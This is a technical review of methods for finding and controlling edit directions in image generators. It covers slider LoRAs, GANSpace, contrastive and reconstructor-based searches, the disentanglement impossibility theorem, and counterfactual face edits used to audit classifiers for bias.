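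One way is to train on examples of different strengths. According to *FlowSlider* (2026), the training data for Kontinuous Kontext came from one model that helped write instructions, another that carried them out, and a morphing method that filled in the intermediate pictures. The strength labels are therefore synthetic, and their quality is limited by the quality of the morphing.

SliderEdit needs no pictures at intermediate edit strengths. It trains a LoRA to cancel an instruction, so that at full strength the model makes the same prediction as it would for "keep the image the same". Lowering the LoRA's strength from 1 to 0 then brings in the edit. Training constrains only the two ends of this range, so it does not ensure that the image changes smoothly between them. *SliderEdit++* (Zarei, Nag and colleagues, 2026) shows hair that keeps its colour over most of the slider's range and then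 changes suddenly.

They add a penalty that pulls the prediction midway between any two settings towards the average of the predictions at those settings. A second penalty does the same for features an image encoder extracts from the picture, and a third limits how sharply the LoRA can react.

The SliderEdit++ paper also introduces a benchmark of 285 pictures with editing instructions, covering features such as lighting, objects and facial attributes. Two AI models judged whether each step along a slider strengthened the edit. SliderEdit++ succeeded on 78% of steps, compared with 70% for Kontinuous Kontext and 62% for the original SliderEdit. Part of the gain comes from a newer image model, since the original training method reached 72% on that model.

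When several sliders are active, one can disturb another. Zarei and colleagues measure the change $\delta_a$ in the model's prediction when they cancel instruction $a$ alone, and penalise

$$\frac{|\delta_a \cdot \delta_b|}{\lVert\delta_a\rVert\,\lVert\delta_b\rVert}.$$

Like InterFaceGAN, this approach uses orthogonality, but between the effects of two edits on the model's output instead of between two directions in latent space. It should catch cases like the age direction that adds glasses despite being orthogonal to the glasses direction. Orthogonal effects are still an imperfect measure of whether two edits are visually independent, since two legitimate edits, such as greying the hair and making it curlier, have to change the same region.

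Another approach blends two prompts without changing the model's weights. Huberman, Mokady and colleagues (2026), in *Token-to-Token Alignment of Text Embeddings for Semantic Blending*, point out that an active and a passive sentence about the same man and cat put the same content in different positions. Averaging two prompts position by position can therefore mix unrelated words. To turn the prompts into a matched pair, their method has a language model rewrite both under the same headings and in parallel phrasing, then matches the pieces of text by the similarity of their vectors.

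Both stages were necessary. On a measure of how well the edit follows its instruction, plain averaging scored 0.19, rewriting alone 0.20, matching alone 0.05 and the full method 0.39. Kontinuous Kontext scored 0.26 on this measure, but its edits were smoother than the full method's.

For some properties, a formula can replace words and labels. *Measured Sliders* (Chen, Wei and Yin, 2026) defines lighting direction as the average brightness of a picture's right half minus that of its left half. The method trains a LoRA to change this number while keeping other measurements, such as saturation and contrast, constant. In a comparison on FLUX.1-dev where only the training target differed, a slider defined by text changed the lighting consistently in 9.6% of tests, while the measured slider did so in 99.8%.

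Some text-based methods do better. The one in *FreeSliders* (2025) needs no training and reached 98.2% on the same model in Chen and colleagues' tests, though only 26.2% on the older SDXL. The measured slider also has an advantage in these tests because they measure the quantity it was trained to change. A bright object on the right would raise that quantity, just as a lamp would. Brightness, which CelebA does not label, is easy to control this way. Nobody has a comparable formula for a smile or old age, so those edits still depend on labels, paired examples or a model that has learned the words.

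## Searching a generator without labels

A generator may have learned many ways to vary a picture that no attribute classifier covers, and around 2020 researchers began searching for them without labels. Such a search needs another property to distinguish meaningful directions from arbitrary ones, and its results depend on how well that property matches what people find meaningful.

### Principal components

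*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) looks for the directions along which a generator's internal codes vary most, assuming that these are the important ones.

The procedure is simplest for StyleGAN, which converts each random code $z$ into a second code $w$. The procedure computes $w$ for a million random values of $z$ and runs principal component analysis on the results, which took about two minutes on a desktop computer. The analysis returns directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ in decreasing order of variance. A user edits a picture by replacing $w$ with $w + x_k v_k$, using a slider to set $x_k$.

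BigGAN, a generator that makes pictures of many kinds of object, has no $w$. Its codes $z$ follow a standard normal distribution, which varies equally in every direction, so there are no principal components to find. Härkönen and colleagues therefore analysed the activations $y_j$ of an early layer instead. For each principal direction $v_k$ in that layer, they computed every sample's coordinate $x_j^k = v_k \cdot (y_j - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average activation. They then found the matching direction in the latent space by least squares:

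$$u_k = \arg\min_u \sum_j \lVert x_j^k\, u - z_j \rVert^2.$$

In every generator studied, only the first 20 or so components made large changes to viewpoint or layout. In pictures of cats, fixing the first eight coordinates and randomising the other 504 kept the pose roughly constant while the cat's appearance changed. Fixing eight random directions instead let almost everything change.

Many components mixed several concepts, though. In a face generator, the second component turned the head and also changed the person's apparent gender. StyleGAN feeds $w$ into each of its layers, so Härkönen and colleagues could apply the edit to only the first three, which gave a purer rotation. The eleventh component controlled hair colour when they applied it to just two layers. A person has to find these layer ranges by moving sliders and looking at the pictures, because the analysis does not supply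 them.

Principal component analysis can separate two concepts, such as age and glasses, only if they are uncorrelated in the codes and have different variances. Suppose instead that each has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.4. The principal components are then $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, with a variance of 1.4, and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, with a variance of 0.6. Moving a code along the first component makes the face older and adds glasses, while moving it along the second makes the face older and removes them.

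Correlations in the training photographs seemed to affect the results. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. Härkönen and colleagues compared some of their face edits with InterFaceGAN's and found their own similar but slightly more entangled. They chose the matching edits by hand and compared them only through example pictures.

### Directions that a second network can recognise

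Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, assume instead that a good direction's effect is easy to distinguish from those of other directions. They keep the generator $G$ fixed and learn $K$ directions at once, as the columns $a_1, \dots, a_K$ of a matrix $A$, together with a second network called the reconstructor.

At each training step, the method draws a random code $z$, a direction number $k$ and a shift $\varepsilon$ between −6 and 6. It generates one picture from $z$ and another from $z + \varepsilon a_k$. The reconstructor receives both pictures and predicts which direction produced the change, $\hat{k}$, and how large the shift was, $\hat{\varepsilon}$. Training adjusts the directions and the reconstructor together to minimise

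$$\mathbb{E}_{z,k,\varepsilon}\Big[L_{\text{class}}(k, \hat{k}) + \lambda\, |\varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon}|\Big],$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong classifications, and $\lambda$ is 0.25.

If two directions both enlarge and brighten an object, the reconstructor will confuse them, so training makes them more different. One might then control size and the other brightness, or one might make the object larger and brighter and the other larger and darker. Both pairs are easy to distinguish, and the objective does not favour the first over the second.

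A very long shift turns every picture into nearly the same picture, which makes the direction trivial to recognise. To prevent this shortcut, Voynov and Babenko fix the length of each column at one, and in some experiments they also keep the columns at right angles to each other. The second term of the objective also helps, because the size of a shift can't be determined once the pictures look nearly the same.

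Eleven people with experience in machine learning judged the results. Each person saw what every direction did to ten random pictures. A direction counted as interpretable if it consistently changed a single, easily interpreted factor. The table compares the learned directions with random ones and with the coordinate axes of the latent space.

| Training pictures | Reconstructor accuracy, random / learned (%) | Interpretable, random (%) | Interpretable, axes (%) | Interpretable, learned (%) |
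|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 46 / 88 | 6 | 0 | 47 |
| Anime faces | 85 / 99 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Celebrity faces | 60 / 90 | 29 | 22 | 30 |
| ImageNet (BigGAN) | 76 / 85 | 19 | 66 | 69 |

The method clearly helped with digits and anime faces. For celebrity faces, it made the directions much easier for the reconstructor to recognise, but people found them no more interpretable than random ones, so a direction can have a distinctive effect that doesn't match anything a person would name.

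The best argument for the method is that it found an edit nobody had asked for, a BigGAN direction that faded the background to white and left the object unchanged. Voynov and Babenko marked the pixels that turned white and used them as training data for a network that separates objects from their backgrounds. On a standard test, this network was competitive with others that had similar supervision, and its training used no hand-drawn outlines of objects.

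### Contrasting the effects of edits

Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021), in *LatentCLR*, look for distinctive effects inside the generator, without a reconstructor. They apply each of $K$ edits to each of $N$ random codes and record how the activations at a chosen layer change:

$$f_i^k = G_{\text{layer}}(z_i + \alpha d_k) - G_{\text{layer}}(z_i).$$

Here $d_k$ is the direction of edit $k$, and $\alpha$ sets its size. The loss for edit $k$ on code $i$ is

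$$-\log \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} \exp\big(\text{sim}(f_i^k, f_j^k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{l \neq k} \exp\big(\text{sim}(f_i^k, f_j^l)/\tau\big)},$$

where sim is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to it. The numerator compares the same edit on different pictures, and the denominator compares it with other edits. Minimising the loss therefore favours edits that change the activations in the same way from any starting point, and in a different way from every other edit. This is called contrastive learning.

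The direction $d_k$ can be a fixed vector, or a small network can compute it from the code being edited. With a network, a concept's direction can vary from code to code. Yüksel and colleagues used this approach to find three kinds of smile in a face generator.

Their user study tested 32 directions on BigGAN's pictures of bulbuls, a kind of songbird. They asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether each edit made an obvious change to the content, and whether the change was meaningful. On average, people judged the change obvious for 17.4 of the 32 directions (54%) and meaningful for 14.4 (45%).

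The paper reports much higher figures, with 82% of directions judged meaningful and 80.6% judged to make an obvious change. These figures match the data only if every answer except "no" counts as a "yes", including "maybe", and the two figures also appear to be swapped. The study did not include random directions for comparison or check whether different people would describe a change the same way.

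A test with attribute classifiers gave a clearer result, but it did not strongly favor LatentCLR, the more complicated method. The average smile score of 500 generated faces was 0.74. Both LatentCLR and GANSpace raised it to 0.99 when adding a smile. When removing one, LatentCLR lowered it to 0.11 and GANSpace to 0.05. Before the test, someone had to identify which of the numbered directions corresponded to smiling.

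### Names from descriptions

All three searches return directions without names, so people have to name the useful ones, discard the rest, and check that each name holds for new pictures. This takes far less work than labelling thousands of faces, because one name covers a whole direction. However, a name based on a few pictures may not fit others. In GANSpace, a direction that added wrinkles to adults had no significant effect on a child's face, and a direction that made pictures bluer could correspond to winter for one class of object and night for another.

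Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, made the naming systematic. They used a version of BigGAN trained on scenes and looked for directions that change a picture in limited ways. For a given code and layer, they searched for the unit-length direction that changed the layer's activations least, while staying at right angles to the directions they had already chosen for other layers.

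They did this for 64 random codes, with 20 directions each, for a total of 1,280. They applied every direction to four kinds of scene: cottages, kitchens, lakes and medinas (outdoor markets). Workers on Mechanical Turk saw one before-and-after pair at a time and described the main changes in a sentence or two. The 5,120 descriptions cost about $307, at six cents each. After cleaning, the descriptions contained 2,800 distinct concepts, of which 1,372 occurred more than once.

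Most descriptions mentioned several changes, such as snow, a darker sky and a colder look. To separate them, Schwettmann and colleagues assumed that each direction is roughly the sum of the directions for the words in its description. Let $D$ be a matrix with one annotated direction per row, and let $W$ record with ones and zeros which words each description contains. The word directions are the rows of the matrix $E$ that minimises

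$$\lVert WE - D \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert E \rVert^2.$$

For example, suppose people describe the direction $(1, 1)$ as "snow, dark" and $(1, 0)$ as "snow". Without the penalty, the solution is $(1, 0)$ for "snow" and $(0, 1)$ for "dark". The search did not have to isolate either concept, because the descriptions make it possible to separate them afterwards.

They then tested whether the names held for new pictures. Participants saw an original picture and four edited versions, and chose the one that showed a given concept, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants chose correctly 66% of the time for new codes within the same kind of scene. Colours and other attributes were the easiest to recognise, and changes in geometry were much harder. For example, everyone recognised "brown" in kitchens, but only 13% recognised "angle".

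Accuracy fell to 39% when the direction came from descriptions of one kind of scene and the test used another. (The paper's text calls this a majority.) Accuracy was 44% for combinations of two concepts, and many of the wrong answers contained one of the two. The names are therefore fairly reliable in the setting where people gave them, but much less reliable in other kinds of scene or in combination.

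Schwettmann and colleagues also collected 6,000 descriptions for each of three kinds of direction: their own layer-based directions, GANSpace's and random ones. People used 3,156 distinct words to describe the layer-based directions, 2,975 for GANSpace's and 2,316 for the random ones. GANSpace's directions scored lower than random ones on two measures of agreement between descriptions. The comparison is a little unfair to GANSpace, because Schwettmann and colleagues applied each direction to the whole code, and many of GANSpace's edits were cleaner when restricted to certain layers.

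### The impossibility theorem

A representation is disentangled if each factor behind the data, such as age or lighting, has its own coordinate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee a disentangled representation.

Their theorem covers any code $z$ with two or more independent coordinates that has a probability density. For every such code, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, and yet

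$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

almost everywhere. Changing any one coordinate of $z$ therefore changes every coordinate of $f(z)$.

A simple case needs only a rotation. Let $z_1$ control smiling and $z_2$ control age, both with independent standard normal values, and let $g$ be the generator. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives

$$\hat{z}_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \hat{z}_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

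The density of a two-dimensional standard normal distribution depends only on the distance from the centre, so $\hat{z}$ is also standard normal. Suppose a second generator, $\hat{g}$, takes $\hat{z}$, rotates it back and passes the result to $g$. Both generators then produce the same pictures with the same probabilities. But a step of length one along the first axis adds one unit of smile in $g$, while in $\hat{g}$ it adds 0.71 units of smile and removes 0.71 units of age.

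It is impossible to tell from pictures alone which generator made them, and Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that even unlimited data would not help. Labels would help because smiling still has a direction in the second generator, $(0.71, 0.71)$, and an attribute classifier's scores would identify it. The full theorem also allows $f$ to be curved, in which case a concept may no longer have a straight direction.

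Principal component analysis fails on the same construction. If the first generator begins by doubling $z_1$, smiling has a variance of 4 and age a variance of 1, so the leading component is smiling. Suppose the second generator begins by doubling $\hat{z}_1$, and its later layers undo both the doubling and the rotation. It makes the same pictures as before, but its leading component is the mixture of more smile and less age.

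### Why the searches work anyway

The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible generator. But a real generator has a particular architecture and is trained on particular photographs, and both favour some codes over others.

BigGAN's codes follow a standard normal distribution, which is the same in every direction. Even so, Voynov and Babenko's assessors found 66% of the coordinate axes interpretable, compared with 19% of random directions. The likely reason is that this version of BigGAN feeds different parts of the code to different layers, and some layers mainly affect layout while others affect colour or texture. These differences between layers also explain why GANSpace's edits are cleaner when restricted to a few layers.

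The directions a search finds also depend on the training data. One of the face generators was trained on carefully aligned photographs, and the first three components that GANSpace found in it included head rotations but no sideways shifts. In a generator trained on badly cropped photographs, the search would probably have found shifts first.

These assumptions can easily fail, as Locatello and colleagues showed by training more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The models learned their codes from scratch, using six methods designed to give each factor its own coordinate. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models did this. The method and the strength of its penalty together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random numbers used in training.

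Good models existed, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without labels. One strategy was to take the settings that worked best on a labelled dataset and use them on another. When both the dataset and the measure of success changed, this strategy did at least as well as a random choice only 55% of the time.

### Pairs that share some factors

Unlabeled pairs of pictures can replace some of the missing assumptions. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm. Some joints have moved, others have not, and the lighting is probably the same, but nobody has to say which factors changed.

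The rotated generator shows why this helps. Two faces with the same smile but different ages, at $z = (1, 0)$ and $z = (1, 2)$, have the same first coordinate. In the rotated code, these faces are at $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 2.12)$, so they differ in both coordinates. Requiring a model to represent each pair by changing only one coordinate can therefore rule out the rotation.

Locatello and colleagues proved that such pairs determine the factors under these conditions:

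- The factors are independent and continuous, and the generator is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.
- The number of factors that change is fixed and known.
- For every factor, two randomly chosen pairs can have that factor, and no other, in common among the factors they share.
- There is unlimited data, and the model matches the distribution of pairs exactly.

The third condition fails if two factors always change together. If every pair that differs in age also differs in glasses, the pairs provide no basis for separating the two factors. Even when all the conditions hold, the result identifies the factors only up to their order and a rescaling of each coordinate. Coordinate 3 may be brightness, possibly running from light to dark, but a person still has to inspect it to identify it.

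In practice, their method does not require the number of changed factors. It encodes both pictures and measures how much each coordinate differs between them. If the difference is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest differences, it treats the coordinate as shared and replaces the two values with their average. On five datasets, it consistently outperformed methods that did not use pairs, especially when few factors changed. The researchers could also select good models without labels, by how well the models reconstructed the pictures. However, they made the pairs by resampling known factors in simple images, such as geometric shapes and a robot arm in a laboratory. Two frames of an ordinary video can differ in many ways at once.

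The kind of pair also matters. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) splits disentanglement into two properties. A coordinate is consistent with a factor if the factor stays the same whenever the coordinate does, even if the rest of the code changes. It is restricted to a factor if changing the coordinate changes no other factor.

Suppose a generator takes a code with two coordinates and draws shapes with size $z_1$ and colour $z_1 + z_2$. The coordinate $z_1$ is consistent with size, because fixing it fixes the size, but it is not restricted to size, because changing it also changes the colour. If size is instead $z_1 + z_2$ and colour is $z_2$, then $z_1$ is restricted to size, because changing it changes only the size, but it is not consistent with size, because the size can still vary with $z_2$ when $z_1$ is fixed.

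Shu and colleagues proved that training a generator on pairs that share a known factor guarantees consistency for that factor, but not restriction. Labels for the factor and comparisons such as "this object is larger than that one" also guarantee only consistency. Pairs in which only the known factor changes guarantee restriction but not consistency. Applying any one of these kinds of supervision to every factor guarantees both properties for all of them.

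An edit needs restriction to leave other concepts alone, and labels for a single concept do not guarantee it. In practice, though, such labels often produce edits that change other concepts very little. Among 864 models trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes, the two properties were strongly correlated, even though each model had supervision for only one of them. Shu and colleagues attribute this correlation to the models' built-in tendencies, and suspect it has led other researchers to believe that labels guarantee more than they do. Their theorems cover generators trained with such data from the start, so they apply only loosely to a direction fitted in a generator that is already trained.

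### Directions and sparse features in diffusion models

Text-to-image models are another source of unlabelled variation, because one prompt can produce many different pictures. *ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses the differences between these pictures to find directions for a single word, such as "cat".

They generate 10,000 pictures from the prompt "A picture of a cat" and repeatedly pick two of them, $x_i$ and $x_j$. They add noise to $x_i$ and let the diffusion model estimate the clean picture. This estimate, $F(e)$, depends on the vector $e$ that represents the word "cat" in the prompt. They then compute how $e$ would have to change to bring the estimate closer to the other picture:

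$$\nabla_e \lVert F(e) - x_j \rVert^2 = 2 J^\top \big(F(e) - x_j\big),$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how the estimate responds to small changes in $e$. Multiplying by $J^\top$ removes any difference between the pictures that the word cannot control. After collecting 10,000 of these gradients, they break them down into directions, either with principal component analysis or with a sparse autoencoder. To edit a picture, they add a direction to $e$.

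A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each input vector from only a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction will then stand for one simple property.

Skierś and colleagues first tried their method on a small diffusion model that draws squares, triangles and circles, for which they knew which attributes varied. The space spanned by the directions they recovered covered at least 94% of the true space for each shape, though for circles they estimated eight dimensions when there were six. This is good evidence that the method finds the right space, but it does not show that individual directions match individual attributes, because any rotation of the directions within that space would get the same score. This is the same ambiguity as in the impossibility theorem.

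On SDXL, a large text-to-image model, moving along the recovered directions changed pictures of cats more than three times as much as moving equally far in random directions. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, picked out the intended attribute as the main difference in 97.7% of edited pairs when the directions came from the sparse autoencoder. In a study with 40 people, participants significantly preferred the method's pictures for diversity and creativity.

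The directions can also restore variety to a faster version of SDXL that tends to produce similar pictures. Adding random combinations of them halved the distance between its pictures of dogs and the original model's, from 50.3 to 25.1 on a standard measure. The directions don't need names for this use, because any plausible variation will do. But a user who wants one particular change needs to know what each direction does, and Skierś and colleagues acknowledge that some of their directions have no clear interpretation.

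*CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a general problem with sparse features in image models. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. This works fairly well for language, where the inputs are separate words. But a smile changes the mouth, cheeks and eyes together, so the pictures that activate a feature most may have several things in common.

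Their method therefore adds the names in a second stage. The first stage needs no labels. It trains a sparse autoencoder on a diffusion model's h-space and turns each activation vector $h$ into a sparse code $s$. The second stage learns a linear map for each concept,

$$\Delta h = W s + b,$$

and adds $\Delta h$ to the activations. It uses 1,000 real pictures and two descriptions, one with the concept and one without it. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ until, according to CLIP, the picture changes in the way the descriptions do, while a penalty keeps the rest of the picture similar. To test the concept, He and colleagues keep only the features with the largest weights in $W$ and strengthen those. Nobody has to label the pictures, but the link to the concept now depends on the captions that CLIP learned from.

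They measure success by dividing the average change in an attribute classifier's score for the target concept by the average change in its scores for other attributes. For "smiling", their method scored 4.47, compared with 3.36 for the best of five editing methods. Concept Sliders scored 0.95, which means it changed other attributes about as much as the smile. The lead was much smaller for the other facial attributes: 1.82 against 1.69 for "young", 2.16 against 2.06 for "beards" and 1.06 against 1.04 for "big nose". All of these scores varied widely between pictures.

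Averaging over the other attributes can also hide a large change in one of them. An edit that always changed the target by 4 points, one of 20 other attributes by 4 points and the remaining 19 not at all would still score 20.

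## Testing a face classifier with edited faces

Unintended changes do more harm when the edited face is used to test another network. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) proposed such a test for face classifiers in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*. They generate a face, move it along the direction for one attribute, and record how a classifier's output changes. For example, if adding makeup changes whether the classifier detects a smile, the classifier may be biased. The generator and classifier are trained independently, unlike those in the next section, where the generator is trained with the classifier.

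### Two measures of sensitivity

Let $G$ be the generator, $f$ the classifier's score between 0 and 1, and $d$ the direction for an attribute. The score sensitivity is the average change in the score:

$$S_{\text{score}}(d) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[f(G(z+d)) - f(G(z))\big].$$

The classification sensitivity is the average change in the decision. Let $y(x)$ be 1 if $f(x)$ is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise:

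$$S_{\text{class}}(d) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[y(G(z+d)) - y(G(z))\big].$$

Suppose adding makeup changes the smile scores of four faces from 0.45 to 0.57, 0.52 to 0.48, 0.90 to 0.96, and 0.20 to 0.26. The score sensitivity is 0.05. The first face flips to "smiling" and the second to "not smiling", so the classification sensitivity is zero even though half the decisions changed. For this reason, Denton and colleagues also count the flips in each direction separately.

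They trained a smile classifier and a generator on CelebA. To find the directions, they trained an encoder to estimate the latent codes of labelled photographs. Then, for each attribute, they fitted a linear classifier to 800 codes with the attribute and 800 without it, balancing smiles and CelebA's "male" label across the two groups. The attributes included youth, heavy makeup, beards and blond hair. They chose not to edit "male" itself, because the result would only reflect a set of stereotyped features.

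The classifier labeled 89.3% of real photographs correctly, but its errors were more common on some kinds of faces. It wrongly labeled 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy makeup as smiling, compared with 12.3% of those without. It also missed 13.0% of smiles on faces with goatees, compared with 6.7% on the rest. We can't tell from these figures whether the goatee itself matters or something that goes with it.

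Editing the faces changed the classifier's scores roughly in proportion to the size of the edit. The change was largest for faces that originally scored near the decision threshold. Some decisions flipped even though the mouth looked the same before and after the edit.

### When the generator is at fault

Denton and colleagues point out that a large sensitivity may occur because the classifier responds to the attribute, or because the edit changed something else that the classifier responds to. Their makeup edits, for example, sometimes changed a person's hair, or added or removed a beard.

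Suppose a step along the makeup direction adds one unit of makeup and also 0.2 units of smile. A fair classifier whose score rises by 0.5 per unit of smile and does not depend on makeup will have a score sensitivity of 0.1. A biased classifier whose score rises by 0.1 per unit of makeup would have the same sensitivity to an edit that changed only makeup. The two effects can also cancel if a classifier's score rises by 0.5 per unit of smile but falls by 0.1 per unit of makeup. The faulty edit then gives a sensitivity of zero, which hides the bias.

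Training both the generator and the classifier on CelebA makes the explanations harder to separate, because the same correlation in the photographs can affect both networks. Denton and colleagues suggest training the generator on a larger and more diverse dataset than the classifier's.

When data is skewed so that two attributes often occur together, the direction found for one tilts toward the other, as the direction for smiling tilted toward open mouths in the first section. In *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) prove for a simple model of latent codes that logistic regression with a penalty on large weights always finds a direction tilted in this way.

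The size of the tilt depends on the strength of the penalty, so comparing the results of two penalties can expose the confounder. Suppose the first coordinate of the code controls smiling and the second controls apparent gender. If one penalty gives $(1, 0.5)$ and another gives $(1, 0.2)$, subtracting the second from the first leaves $(0, 0.3)$, which changes only the apparent gender.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on a subset of CelebA in which 75% of the smiling faces were young women and 75% of the non-smiling faces were older men. They obtained a combined direction using only the smile labels, and it visibly changed gender and age. They chose how much to subtract by editing 100 pictures and using CLIP to check that the smiles stayed the same. An auditor could use the same method to see what else a direction changes before relying on it, although CLIP's own associations could skew the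 results.

### Human raters

Another remedy is to have people record what each edit changed. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tested two gender classifiers this way in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. They found the directions using people's labels for 5,000 generated faces, which avoided the biases of an attribute classifier. They made the directions orthogonal and generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, one for each combination of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance.

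People then labelled these faces too, for a total of 520,000 annotations, which cost about $6,200 (1.2 cents each) and took about ten hours to collect. The researchers discarded faces that looked fake or ambiguous, and judged the classifiers against people's labels rather than the attributes the edits were supposed to produce. They then used a regression to estimate each attribute's effect on the error rate, holding the other labelled attributes constant.

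On real portraits of members of parliament, both classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women. On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect on errors, while hair length, facial hair, makeup and age did affect them. Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the difference to a correlation between hair length and skin colour in the portraits, where very few light-skinned women have short hair.

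This is a plausible explanation, but the generated faces had confounders of their own. Lengthening a man's hair often added a beard, and making a dark-skinned face look female tended to add earrings. Nobody had labelled earrings, so the regression could not account for them. Since earrings could help a classifier recognise dark-skinned women, they may have hidden a real effect of skin colour.

### Automatic checks

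Labelling on this scale limits how many attributes a test can cover. *Counterface* (Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the human work with automatic checks. Its dataset tests face recognition systems, which should still match a face to the same person after an edit. It covers 20 attributes in each of eight demographic groups, for 160 combinations.

They generated 900 candidate pairs for each combination and set three requirements:

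- **Validity:** the edited face has no unnatural distortions and still shows the same person.
- **Correctness:** the intended attribute has changed.
- **Specificity:** the other listed attributes have not changed, apart from closely related ones.

The researchers used one set of detectors to check for distortions and vision-language models to answer questions about the attributes. They tuned the editing methods beforehand to preserve identity. They did not check identity with a face recognition model, because that would have favoured faces such models already recognise.

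The correctness check matters because generators can fail to produce unusual combinations of features. For example, the method in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) suppresses the edit when a user tries to add a beard to a woman's face, a combination that is rare in CelebA. A classifier would then appear insensitive to beards only because the picture had barely changed.

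Specificity, the third requirement, was the hardest to meet. Of the 26,733 pairs that met the first two, only 11,821 met it, so more than half of the otherwise successful edits also changed something else. When Ramesh and colleagues dropped this requirement, the error rates of all six recognition systems rose for most combinations, with large increases for facial hair and for items that cover the face. This is direct evidence that edits with unintended changes can exaggerate a system's weaknesses.

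However, in a survey of a sample of pairs, a majority of raters agreed with the attribute checks on only 62.6% of the accepted pairs. The 84% figure that the paper emphasises counts a pair if even one rater agreed. For skin tone in East Asian women, the chosen model matched human answers only 46.7% of the time. Specificity also covers only the listed attributes, so an unlisted one, such as earrings, could change unnoticed.

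### Edits restricted to one region

Limiting an edit to certain areas of an image prevents some unwanted changes that nobody thought to list. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (Sirotkin, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues, 2024) uses two networks to locate people and their visible skin. A generator then redraws only those areas as a man's or a woman's, so clothing and background stay the same.

Sirotkin and colleagues used the edited pictures to measure gender bias in a CLIP model. On real photographs, the model recognised 78.4% of men and 92.8% of women, a gap of 14.4 percentage points. The gap was 5.0 points on the edited pictures and 0.5 points on a competing set of fully generated pictures. They take this as evidence that the model's bias can be measured more accurately with their pictures, although the gap on them is only about a third of the gap on real photographs.

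The comparison is hard to interpret. Some of the gap on real photographs may come from differences in clothing and setting, which the edits are meant to remove, but the generator may also have made the sexes easier to tell apart. A mask can't prevent changes inside it, and Sirotkin and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may still add makeup to women and beards to men.

Differences between groups can persist even when the scene is fixed. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made ten versions of each of 48 photographs of people at work, changing only the apparent race and gender of the face. When vision-language models had to choose which of two versions showed the higher earner, they tended to pick the man.

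### Five detectors of synthetic faces

A researcher can also generate faces with every combination of attributes, rather than edit individual faces, and compare groups that differ in only one attribute. *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* (Lamsaf, Cascone and colleagues, 2025) tested five detectors this way. Detectors are networks that try to distinguish generated faces from real photographs. The study covered 25 attributes, including age, hair, skin tone, face shape and makeup. Two generators, StyleGAN and Stable Diffusion, each made four faces for each of the 46,656 combinations.

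For an attribute $a$, let $c$ be a combination of the other attributes and $\text{TPR}$ the share of generated faces that a detector catches at threshold $t$. The bias measure is

$$\text{brisk}(a) = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big[\text{TPR}(a{=}1, c, t) - \text{TPR}(a{=}0, c, t)\Big]\,dt,$$

where $C$ is the set of all such combinations. A positive value means that the detector catches more generated faces when they have the attribute.

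Comparing similar faces makes small biases easier to detect. For one detector, comparing all faces with and without heavy makeup gave a p-value of 0.72, while comparing them within combinations gave a p-value below 0.001.

Lamsaf and colleagues ran 250 tests, one for each combination of 25 attributes, five detectors and two generators. At a significance threshold of 0.01, two or three tests would be expected to come out positive by chance even if no detector were biased. They therefore divided the threshold by 250, to $4 \times 10^{-5}$, which keeps the chance of even one false positive to at most 1%.

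Even so, 100 of the 250 results remained significant. Baldness and the absence of makeup had significant effects most often, each in eight of the ten pairings of detector and generator, followed by wavy hair in seven. Oval faces, round faces and children each produced only one significant result. With so many images, even a slight difference can be significant. The larger differences were around five percentage points.

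Lamsaf and colleagues argue that the biases don't come from the generators, because different detectors showed different patterns on the same images. I don't think this rules the generators out. Two of the detectors had significant biases on StyleGAN's faces but not on Stable Diffusion's. A generator may also leave more visible traces when it draws a bald head, and detectors that rely on different traces would then respond differently to the same images.

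### From generated faces to real photographs

If an edit changes only the intended attribute, the test shows that the attribute causes the classifier's output to change, at least for faces the generator can make. It does not measure the error rate for any group of real people, because they differ in many attributes at once and may have faces the generator never produces. Lamsaf and colleagues found that biases on generated faces were generally present in CelebA photographs too, but the patterns varied between detectors.

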